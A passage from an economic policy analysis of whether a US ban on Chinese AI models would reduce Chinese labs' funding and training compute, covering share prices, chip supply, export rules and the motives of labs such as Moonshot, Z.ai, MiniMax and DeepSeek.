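The lock-ups on Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares began to end in early July, part of a wave of expiries due to bring shares worth $11.5 billion to the Hong Kong market, according to Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026). Moonshot, a rival of both companies, released K3 on 16 July. The next day Z.ai's shares fell by 28.5% to HK$1,107 and MiniMax's by 15.6% to HK$216, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026).

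Axios reported on 20 July that officials were again considering measures against Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The next day, *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026), in International Business Times, covered Bessent's threat of sanctions. The two stories came too close together for a study of share prices to separate their effects.

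Neither seems to have frightened investors much. Z.ai's shares closed at about HK$1,281 on 27 July and MiniMax's at about HK$230, judging by the next morning's prices and percentage falls in 界面新闻's *AI概念股观察｜7月28日早盘港股大模型股普跌，调整期更考验商业化兑现* (2026). Z.ai had risen by about 16% and MiniMax by about 6% since the last close before the Axios report.

The shares might still have risen more without the threats, since investors may have been correcting for having oversold them after K3. Z.ai's investors also had particular reason to stay calm, because Washington's main target was Moonshot, the competitor that had just taken a third off Z.ai's value, and Z.ai was already on the Entity List.

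On the morning of 28 July, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, Z.ai's shares fell by 18.5% and MiniMax's by 9.9%, while the Hang Seng Tech index of Hong Kong technology shares rose by 0.34%. 界面新闻 attributed the falls to changes in investors' appetite for risk and in what they thought the companies were worth, and didn't mention Washington. An event study of the ban report that carelessly included that morning would find a large negative effect and could easily misattribute it to American policy.

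The reaction to K3 is more informative than the reaction to the threats because it was so large. Z.ai lost about $36 billion of market value in two days, roughly what investors thought all of Moonshot was worth that month. Taboga interprets the reaction as a sign that K3 gave customers another credible supplier at the same level of quality and price. But he warns against attributing the falls to K3 alone, because company results, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came at the same time.

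Investors evidently cut a lab's value when they expect it to sell less. But Z.ai's value fell 35%, almost three times the loss in the 30% row of the example, and the company raised $5 billion two months later. This makes it doubtful that a fall of 5% or 10% would stop Z.ai from training a model. Valuations may still affect funding, though, because Z.ai's sales had grown enormously in the meantime.

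### The October and November announcements

There was no widely noticed fall in Z.ai's or MiniMax's shares after the DeepSeek order was published on 20 October or after a disclosure rule was reported on 18 November. This is only weak evidence that investors were unconcerned, because DeepSeek has no listed shares and the order covered federal agencies, which were never going to be important customers of Z.ai or MiniMax. Some investors might even have expected both companies to gain a little from a rule against a competitor.

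The disclosure rule would affect private businesses, so it is closer to a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. But officials hadn't decided whether to adopt it, and the timing of the news makes investors' reaction hard to interpret. ChinaTechNews reported that people in Washington were already calling for a tougher line on China, partly because smugglers had sent Nvidia chips there and gone unpunished. Investors may therefore have expected some new measure before they read about this one.

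### Which labs depend on investors

MiniMax is probably the most exposed of the four startups. It has no rich parent company, it earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, and its losses are large. Its market value fell from $17.7 billion on 17 June to $9.6 billion a month later, although no American restriction had taken effect. Selling a 10% stake would have raised about $800 million less on the later date. A further fall caused by a ban would be much harder for MiniMax to absorb than for Z.ai.

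Moonshot also depends on investors, especially while it prepares to list, but two of its shareholders, Alibaba and Tencent, have reasons to stay that an ordinary fund lacks. They can gain from Moonshot's success in ways unrelated to American customers, for instance by selling it computing power. An ordinary fund profits only if Moonshot's shares rise or pay dividends.

DeepSeek is better protected because its founder, Liang, supplied two-fifths of its only outside round. Its other investors could refuse to contribute again, but Liang could pay for a good deal of training without them. Labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi are the best protected. Between 15 and 17 July Alibaba's shares fell by 0.7% and Tencent's by 1.3%, while Xiaomi's rose by 3.9%. Taboga thinks these companies were safer because they can make money from their models through other products and customers. Their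 AI labs may also be too small a part of the business to move the share price, in which case the prices are weak evidence of what investors expect the labs to earn.

How soon a ban affected any startup's funding would depend on when the startup next needed to raise money. A fall in the share price doesn't reduce the cash a lab already has, although it can make researchers who are paid partly in shares harder to keep. Z.ai could probably train for at least a year without selling any more shares after September, so a ban in early 2027 would affect its funding slowly, but Moonshot would feel the effect immediately if a ban came in the weeks before it listed.

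### Sanctions and foreign investors

Sanctions could keep some investors from buying a lab's shares at any price, though how many depends on the type of measure. The Entity List, for example, restricts exports but doesn't forbid investment. Z.ai had been on it for a year when it listed in Hong Kong, and its share price rose more than tenfold by June.

If Treasury imposed its strictest sanctions on Moonshot, American funds couldn't buy its shares, and Goldman Sachs, which is helping to arrange its listing, would have to withdraw. Such an order wouldn't directly bind investors from other countries, but the United States can threaten to punish foreigners who deal with a sanctioned company, so many international banks would refuse to handle the shares.

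A milder Treasury list only bars Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese companies. In December 2021 Treasury added SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, a few days before it was due to list in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the offering, excluded American buyers and still raised about $740 million that month, much of it from Chinese state-backed funds. Moonshot wants to raise about four times as much, but its experience might well be similar.

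American investors already matter less to these labs than they once did. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has prohibited Americans from buying stakes in private Chinese companies that train the largest AI models, though it exempts publicly traded shares. Under Beijing's rules, Moonshot also had to dismantle its overseas holding company before it could list, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Most of the backers named in reports of Moonshot's funding are Chinese.

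Listed companies have more foreign investment to lose. Z.ai and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech index on 8 June, so international funds that track the index now hold their shares. If sanctions forced American funds to sell, their share prices would fall, and each company would raise less from its next share sale in Hong Kong. A Shanghai listing would give Z.ai a separate group of buyers, most of them Chinese.

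A Chinese lab could easily lose more money if foreign investors left than if American customers did. If foreigners would have bought a third of Moonshot's $3 billion share sale, sanctions might leave it $1 billion short, compared with a loss of $289 million in the 30% row of the present-value example. But Moonshot would lose that billion even if no American business had ever used Kimi, and a rule that applied only to American customers would leave foreign investors as free to buy its shares as before.

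## Whether money or chips limits training

Money helps a lab train models only if the lab can buy compute with it. American export controls forbid companies to sell Nvidia's best chips to China, so a Chinese lab may have more money than it can spend on chips. In that case, losing some of the money would not slow its training.

The compute a lab has for training is

training compute = min(M ÷ p, A) − I

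where M is the money it can spend on compute, p is the price of a unit of compute, A is the amount that suppliers can provide, and I is the amount it uses for inference. The term min(M ÷ p, A) means the smaller of what the lab can afford and what it can obtain. The smaller one is called the binding constraint, because only a change in that one makes a difference.

### Losing API customers

Suppose a server full of AI chips costs $500,000 a year to rent. A lab with $400 million a year for compute, including $100 million from American businesses that use its API, can afford 800 servers. It needs 100 to serve those businesses and 200 to serve everyone else.

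If suppliers have 1,500 servers to rent, the lab is limited by money and rents only 800. It uses 300 to serve customers and the other 500 to train. After a ban, it has $300 million and can afford only 600 servers. Its remaining customers need 200, which leaves 400 for training, a fifth fewer than before.

If suppliers have only 500 servers, the lab is short of chips. It uses 300 for customers, trains with 200 and has $150 million left over. After a ban meant to slow the lab, it can still afford all 500 servers, and the 100 that used to serve Americans are free. If it uses those for training too, it has 300 training servers, 50% more than before, and can train faster.

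With 700 servers available, a shortage of chips limits the lab's training before the ban, and a shortage of money limits it afterward. The lab trains with 400 servers in both cases.

If other customers are waiting, a lab with spare chips could serve them instead of doing more training. Some of the chips might also be unsuitable for training a very large model, which takes thousands of chips joined by a fast network, whereas small, scattered groups can handle inference. But reinforcement learning also requires inference, because the model produces huge numbers of practice answers and the lab rewards the good ones. Most spare chips would therefore be of some use for training.

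### Losing licence income

American hosts that share their revenue with a lab run its model on their own machines. Suppose the lab in the example sells nothing to Americans through its API but receives $50 million a year from American hosts, the same amount it kept from API sales after the cost of serving customers. A ban would then cost the lab $50 million a year and free none of its servers.

| Servers available | Training servers before and after losing API customers | Training servers before and after losing licence income |
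|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (short of money) | 500, then 400 | 500, then 400 |
| 700 | 400, then 400 | 500, then 400 |
| 500 (short of chips) | 200, then 300 | 300, then 300 |

Losing licence income can reduce training or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. The last row also shows why a lab short of chips would prefer that American customers use hosts, since it can then train with 300 servers instead of 200 while still earning American money. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that publishing K3's weights lets Moonshot "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. If Chinese labs come to earn more of their American income through hosts, a ban is less likely to increase their training by accident.

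### Evidence of a chip shortage

Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions is the best-known sign that Chinese labs lack chips. TechNode (2026) reported that requests in the 48 hours after K3's launch far exceeded the company's projections and pushed its machines close to their limit. Moonshot promised all its available compute to existing subscribers.

However, the pause is weaker evidence about training than it might seem. It applied only to new consumer subscriptions, and any company that underestimates demand can run out of machines for a few weeks, even if it is free to buy more.

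But Moonshot had been short of compute for months. After releasing an earlier model, K2.5, it had to tighten the limits on how many tokens API customers could use per minute. Some businesses promised or prepaid tens of millions of dollars for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Customers who pay in advance can help a lab buy machines, so losing them would hurt the lab more than losing customers who pay as they go.

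Chinese labs often say they lack chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said early in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. These statements could be partly self-serving, because a shortage excuses a lab for trailing its American rivals and makes its engineers look clever. But Moonshot's plans suggest the shortage is real. It has discussed a Kimi K4 much larger than K3, but The Information reported that training it would take more advanced Nvidia chips than the company has.

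In April, Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited capital, as well as export controls, kept compute from Chinese labs, particularly the startups. Investors have since given several of those startups billions of dollars, so chips are now more likely to be the limit. Yet Z.ai reported that its compute shortage had eased after its share sale in September, so it had probably been short of money as well as chips.

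Alibaba isn't short of money. It spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital projects between July and September, more than Moonshot raised in its two big rounds of 2026. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November, Alibaba warned that this could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press). A consultant in Beijing told Chan that Chinese businesses still had a lot of "untapped demand" for Alibaba's AI services. If Alibaba lost American customers, it could therefore use the machines that had served them to serve Chinese customers.

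### China's own chips and smuggled ones

Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. According to Kyle Chan's testimony, Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and a smaller company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000 chips.

Those totals make China's supply look larger than it is, because each chip is much less powerful than one of Nvidia's. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and the United States 6.89 million. If the Huawei estimates mainly reflect the 750,000 Ascends, it takes between 5 and 12 of them to match one B300. Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, which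 uses more electricity.

The main obstacle is manufacturing. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. They print each layer in several passes on older machines instead, so more chips come out faulty and each good one costs more. The factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, to 100,000 wafers a year (wafers are the silicon discs from which chips are cut). Extra money can't overcome this quickly, because an AI lab that offers Huawei twice the price mostly takes chips from another Chinese buyer.

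Smuggling adds a large but very uncertain amount of compute. One analysis that Feith cites estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Feith wants stricter controls, so he has some reason to stress both China's weakness in chipmaking and the extent of smuggling. But these have opposite implications for the revenue argument. If Chinese factories were the only source of chips, extra money would do little for Chinese labs as a group, whereas smugglers will sell more to anyone who pays enough.

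One recent deal suggests how much renting Nvidia servers in China might cost. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that Bloomberg saw financing documents in which Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. The owner had bought the servers from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

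If the documents are accurate, Moonshot agreed to rent servers for about $2 million each. Bloomberg estimates that this is 350% more than the American rate, which would be about $450,000. A lab that pays the Chinese price gets less than a quarter as much compute for its money. But a chip shortage often takes the form of a very high price, and a lab with more money can still buy more compute. The limit A in the formula is therefore less rigid than in the example.

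### Renting data centres abroad

Chinese labs have also rented chips in other countries, where money buys more compute, and used them over the internet. Until November 2026, American rules did not stop cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Feith told senators that Chinese companies had rented machines in South-East Asia, the Middle East and even Ashburn, Virginia.

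Moonshot was looking for such machines in Europe in the autumn, mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Renting inference capacity abroad can also help training, because a lab that serves its foreign customers from Europe can train on the machines in China that used to serve them.

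On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had also acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu reported. Kratsios published no evidence with the allegation. Moonshot denied his other charge, that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable, but did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were gaining access to advanced American chips, according to The Information.

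Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including some from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300 and GB300. This supports part of what Kratsios said, but it doesn't establish where the chips were or whether Moonshot broke the law. Renting them abroad was probably legal at the time. The rules on buying them abroad were unclear until 31 May, when the Commerce Department said that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence too.

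If Moonshot did train in Thailand, as alleged, the case for cutting its income is stronger. A lab that can rent or buy advanced chips abroad is limited at least partly by its budget, and American customers contribute to that budget.

### The November rule

The United States closed much of this route on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Few cloud companies could risk losing their supply of American chips to keep one Chinese customer. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia,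 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think diversion to China is most likely.

That same week, Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the clearest case so far of a lab that could afford compute but couldn't get it. By the end of the month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a crisis for Chinese labs generally, as American companies also moved to stop distillation.

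The rule still lets labs rent some compute. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on the speed and precision of a chip's arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. A lab therefore can't easily assemble a big training cluster from small pieces. Inference is easier to divide, so a lab might legally rent 500 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, serve foreign customers with them and keep its own machines for training.

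The government could also weaken the rule or grant licences, which it will consider case by case. It issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during what Tang (2026) calls "a fragile truce on trade" (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Washington has reversed a chip restriction before. It blocked exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

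### Amodei's case for chip controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in late July that the United States should restrict chips and leave American businesses free to use Chinese models. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that he most fears an authoritarian government, above all China's, building more powerful AI than America's. Such a government could use the AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it "certainly irrelevant" to that danger whether American businesses use Chinese models. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security.

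Amodei's second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model itself will have dangerous aims. He thinks a ban on business use would not help against these dangers either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His direct remedy for the first danger is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. He bases this on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as labs train them with more compute. Because China makes few advanced chips, he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He also wants action against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the frontier using fewer chips, but not past it. His third proposal,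 compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, is aimed mainly at misuse.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells closed models and Chinese labs offer cheaper ones to the same customers. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal, and his opposition to a ban goes against his company's narrow interest. But the measures he supports, chip controls and action against distillation, would also help Anthropic. They would make its Chinese competitors' models worse everywhere, while a ban would remove those competitors from one country. Whatever his motives, his claim about Chinese chip production agrees with the Institute for Progress's estimates.

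CEPA published a partial rebuttal in August. It agreed that compute would probably decide the AI race but expected chip restrictions to gain American companies only "a handful of years", because China has the talent and resources to develop its own chipmaking. Even if CEPA is right, chip restrictions would delay Chinese labs far more than a ban on business use could by cutting a lab's research budget by a few per cent.

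### Where money and chips work together

Amodei calls American customers' use of Chinese models irrelevant to what a government might do with a powerful model, but his statement doesn't discuss whether those customers help pay for training. The Chinese state could finance a secret military model itself, but it would probably rely on engineers and methods that labs had developed partly with commercial income.

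Supporters of a ban can also reply that it would add to the effect of chip controls wherever a lab can rent compute or buy it from smugglers. On this view, chip controls raise the price a lab pays for compute, and a ban on American business use would reduce what it can spend. For a lab short of money, halving the budget or doubling the price would halve the compute it can buy, and doing both would leave it with a quarter.

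The reply is right about how the two combine, but the profit at stake in current sales is small. At August's pace, a ban might cost Moonshot $5 million to $30 million of gross profit a year. The larger sum would rent 67 B300 servers at the American price of about $450,000 each, but only 15 at the Qingyang price. Lost investment could matter more. If a ban reduced the proceeds of a share sale by $289 million, the highest estimate for an American share of up to 30%, Moonshot could rent about 640 fewer servers at the American price or about 140 fewer at the Qingyang price.

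The stricter the chip controls, therefore, the less a ban would reduce training. When servers are more expensive, each dollar of lost American income would have bought fewer of them. If the controls keep a lab from buying more servers at any price, losing API customers doesn't reduce its training compute and may free some that had been serving them. A ban would reduce training most if Washington relaxed the November rule and Chinese labs could again rent as many foreign machines as they could afford.

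## Aims other than revenue

Some Chinese labs would probably keep training frontier models even if they expected to sell little. A founder may want to build human-level AI regardless of what it earns, or a large company may need a good model to protect its existing business. A lab with such an aim has little reason to cancel a model because Americans can't buy it. But it still has to pay for the model, so these aims weaken the return effect much more than the funding effect.

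### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026). Liang said that DeepSeek was pursuing only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, and that its products were by-products of that work. He compared the money on offer now to sesame seeds and the money that would come later to a watermelon. He thought DeepSeek was still very far from turning fully to commercial business.

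Liang also said he didn't find selling API access especially attractive, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Elsewhere. DeepSeek needed only a few people to run its API and had no sales staff. He wanted the company's models to be useful to its own researchers first, because he thought that was the fastest way to AGI. A lab that trains a model for its own use would want the model even if nobody could buy it.

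Liang had a reason to talk this way, since investors who accept such terms can't easily complain later about weak sales. But DeepSeek's prices partly support what he said. He said the company charges just enough to recover the cost of a batch of servers in ten months, and that doubling the price would hardly reduce use. If so, doubling it would have brought in about $71 million more in the first seven months of 2026. That is about four times the gross profit DeepSeek would have made from American businesses in those months, even if they accounted for 30% of its sales.

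The low price also has a commercial purpose. Any host can sell DeepSeek's open models, and Liang said that his prices are too low for other hosts to make a profit. If he had doubled his prices, some customers would probably have moved to a cheaper host, so DeepSeek was giving up less than $71 million. DeepSeek also isn't selling at a loss. Liang said that a ten-month payback means earning about six times what the company spends, which fits the 82.9% gross margin that The Information reported.

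A lab that cares little about profit can still run short of money. Liang told investors that only a lack of resources had kept DeepSeek from training larger models, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. A founder who thinks that way would spend most of any extra money on training and cut training to cover most of any loss. But DeepSeek's American sales are trivial compared with the money it gets from investors. The company reportedly raised another $15 billion in October, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. At the upper estimate, losing its American sales would cost DeepSeek $30 million a year in gross profit, or 0.2% of that sum.

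Outside money may change DeepSeek, though. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which it hopes to complete in 2027, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reported that Liang told prospective investors that the company's first few dozen employees never had profit or a listing in mind. Public shareholders may be less patient than those who invested after hearing this.

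*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why investors might not mind weak sales. After visiting an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin wrote that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that investors value it for its reputation as a national champion and because they expect the state to support it. The national AI fund is already a shareholder. If Graylin is right, losing American customers would hardly affect what investors will pay for DeepSeek's shares.

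### Large companies and their rivals

Alibaba can earn money from a model it gives away, because some of the businesses that use the model will rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and brings in $3 billion of cloud business. If a fifth of that is profit, Alibaba earns $600 million, which more than covers the training. An American company that runs the same model on Amazon's machines adds nothing to that profit, so banning its use of the model wouldn't change Alibaba's decision to train it. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese cloud companies were expanding their AI services abroad mostly in emerging markets.

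ByteDance and Tencent have to defend their apps against competitors with better AI assistants. A company that earns $25 billion a year and expects to lose 5% of it to such a competitor would do well to spend $1 billion a year on models that bring in no sales. But it doesn't have to train those models itself. Tencent has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and China Money Network suggested that closer ties with DeepSeek could help Tencent keep up with domestic rivals. The need to defend WeChat therefore gives Tencent a stronger reason to make sure that somebody in China trains a strong model than to train one itself.

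Labs also compete for researchers, who like to work on models that others admire. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) writes that a popular open model helps a new lab attract talent as well as capital and customers, and gives Moonshot and MiniMax as examples. Liang told investors that publishing weights gives his staff a sense of achievement and holds the company together. He was confident of reaching AGI as long as his team stayed.

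This rivalry gives labs a reason to train that is unrelated to American customers, but it makes a loss of income more dangerous. More than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and far fewer a year later. Liang expects more labs to drop out. A lab that can't afford one generation of models may lose its best researchers and never catch up. But those researchers would probably join another Chinese lab, so a ban could ruin one company without slowing China's AI development much.

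### What the state wants

American experts on China mostly doubt that its government is racing towards AGI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, for example in factories, hospitals and public services. They are especially keen on robots, a key target for a new $138 billion national venture fund. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, describes a race for widespread use, and adds that China's cheap models reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's main supplier.

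If Lohn is right, American users are valuable to Beijing even when they pay nothing. A ban would take away some of those users, but Beijing wouldn't necessarily support less training as a result. It might fund more training to win users in other countries.

Luong explains how wide use could improve Chinese AI. When a lab publishes a model, outside developers improve it, other labs learn from their work, and the next models attract more developers. Factories that use AI also collect data unavailable on the internet, which engineers use to improve the models. In one factory in Guangdong, AI that inspects products through high-definition cameras has cut equipment repairs by 20% and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The state encourages this with subsidies. Three regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half.

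American businesses are not involved in what happens in Chinese factories. They help developers elsewhere only if they publish their improvements, which companies like Harvey and Thomson Reuters have little reason to do. A ban would therefore do little damage to the process Luong describes.

But adopting AI in industry doesn't require much frontier training. Luong expects industry to rely mostly on small, specialised models, and a factory can build one from a year-old open model. Labs do use larger models to improve small ones, as DeepSeek did when it trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output. Even so, the industrial plans are better evidence that China will keep using AI than that the state would pay for Moonshot's next Kimi model if the company couldn't.

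Beijing has already held its labs back for the sake of self-reliance. Citing what Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the Senate in April, Lohn testified that China had bought none of the American AI chips that Washington began to allow in late 2025. Lohn concluded that the Communist Party wanted to build up domestic chipmakers even if that meant shortages. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, gave a similar account on the Trivium China Podcast, adding that AI companies were pleading for as many chips as they could get. Keeping chips from the labs shows that Beijing puts self-reliance ahead of both their sales and their next training runs.

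### Beijing's controls on model exports

Chinese officials have also considered limiting foreigners' access to Chinese models. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) said the limits could cover both open and closed models, but might apply only to future ones and might never take effect. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). If the state had kept the best models at home, it would have given up a great deal of foreign revenue for security.

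Companies warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Xi Jinping then told the Shanghai conference that the world should encourage open-source development, but also called for stronger safeguards. At the conference, leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights.

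On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a fairly mild draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) counted 23 AI technologies among the additions. Stan reported further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

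| What a company offers abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a model through an API, app or website | Free |
| Technology that is already public, including published weights | Free |
| A large model that exceeds a set limit on training compute, size or capability | Restricted, with simpler licences for open-source releases |
| A model trained on "important data" | Restricted, whatever its size |
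| A model trained on "core data" | Banned |
| An agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |

The rules would apply to large models that exceed 10²⁶ operations of training compute, exceed 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max both exceed the parameter limit, so the rules would cover models like the labs' best, although not weights that are already public.

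Beijing has so far only required companies to register certain transfers, starting on the day of the proposal. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad, according to the CCTV-linked account. Registration has evidently not stopped major releases, since Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 that month and Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro in early November. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final list by early December.

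The draft is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would sacrifice foreign sales. It regulates model weights, which foreigners mostly download for free, but not the services they pay Chinese labs for. Its outright bans do put security ahead of sales, but they cover products that few American businesses would buy.

Strict licensing of weights could raise the labs' income. In the earlier example, American businesses spent $1 million on Chinese models, and the labs had $175,000 left after paying for inference. Suppose Beijing kept all new weights in China. If half of the customers who had used hosts or their own machines moved to the labs' APIs and the rest switched to American models, the labs would receive $600,000 and have $300,000 left after paying for inference. An American ban would therefore cost them more.

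Slow licensing would be worse for the labs. Schaefer expected officials to let foreigners use a new model online at once but make them wait for the weights. She pointed out that the commerce ministry has been very slow to approve exports of rare earths, even when everyone involved wanted the sale. A few months' delay could easily leave a lab releasing the weights of a model that its competitors had already beaten.

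### Signs that sales matter more

The startups increasingly behave like companies that need customers. Z.ai doubled its average API price between January and August, and Moonshot began to demand contracts from hosts. Alibaba kept some of its best weights private for several months, which lab leaders in Shanghai described to Graylin as a business decision, not a political one. Liang told investors that Z.ai's openness, unlike DeepSeek's, felt "forced". He was describing a competitor, but Z.ai did initially keep some recent models closed.

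Higher prices don't prove that a lab trains models to make money. Z.ai was short of compute for much of that period, and any company with more customers than it can serve has reason to charge more. A lab that wants to build AGI also needs income to do so. Stock market listings are better evidence of commercial pressure, because a listed company has to publish its sales and explain them to shareholders, who can quickly sell their shares. Z.ai's managers now give analysts targets for revenue and margins.

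Graylin considers foreign demand the main source of the labs' growth, because Chinese customers pay little for AI apart from video generation. MiniMax's accounts only partly support him, since most of its revenue is foreign but its Chinese sales are growing faster. More persuasively, Graylin reports that central and local governments want to buy stakes in AI startups, and that startups planning to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers distrust state-owned companies. Startups that turn down investment for this reason must value foreign sales highly.

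A lab's priorities may show most clearly when research and customers compete for the same resources. When demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, the company promised all its available compute to existing subscribers. Liang, by contrast, admitted that many of DeepSeek's products are incomplete and said the company had chosen not to fix them so it could concentrate on research.

### Which labs depend on sales

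The table ranks the main labs from most to least dependent on selling their models. The ranking is a judgement based on their accounts, funding and behaviour.

| Lab | Dependence on sales | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | High | Large losses, mostly foreign revenue and no rich parent company |
| Moonshot | High | Preparing to list and attracting investors with fast growth in sales |
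| Z.ai | Fairly high | Answers to public shareholders but has $5 billion in new funding |
| Alibaba | Moderate | Needs customers for its cloud more than for Qwen itself |
| DeepSeek | Low | A founder who wants AGI and has ample money from investors |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi | Low | Train models largely to improve their own apps and devices |

A return effect is therefore most likely at MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. But even a lab that cares only about sales may have to keep training after a ban, because customers in other countries also want the latest model. Suppose a lab would earn $500 million after serving costs with a competitive new model and $100 million without one, making the new model worth $400 million to it. If a ban cut both figures by a fifth, the new model would still be worth $320 million. The ban would stop the lab from training it only if training cost between $320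 million and $400 million. Above that range, the lab wouldn't have trained the model even without a ban.

### Open or closed weights after a ban

Losing American customers might change how a lab releases its models more than how many it trains. Publishing a model's weights attracts some paying customers, but the lab loses others to companies that host the same model. A lab that cares about profit publishes the weights when it expects to gain more than it loses.

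A ban on American use would remove American businesses from both sides of that calculation, which could change a lab's decision in either direction. Suppose publishing its weights would bring a lab $20 million from new American customers but lose it $50 million in sales to American hosts, while in other countries it would gain $40 million and lose $25 million. Without a ban, publishing would lose the lab $15 million overall, so it would keep the weights private. With a ban, publishing would gain it $15 million, so it would publish. If the gain and loss were swapped in each market, publishing would gain the lab $15 million without a ban and lose it $15 million with one, so the ban would lead it to stop publishing.

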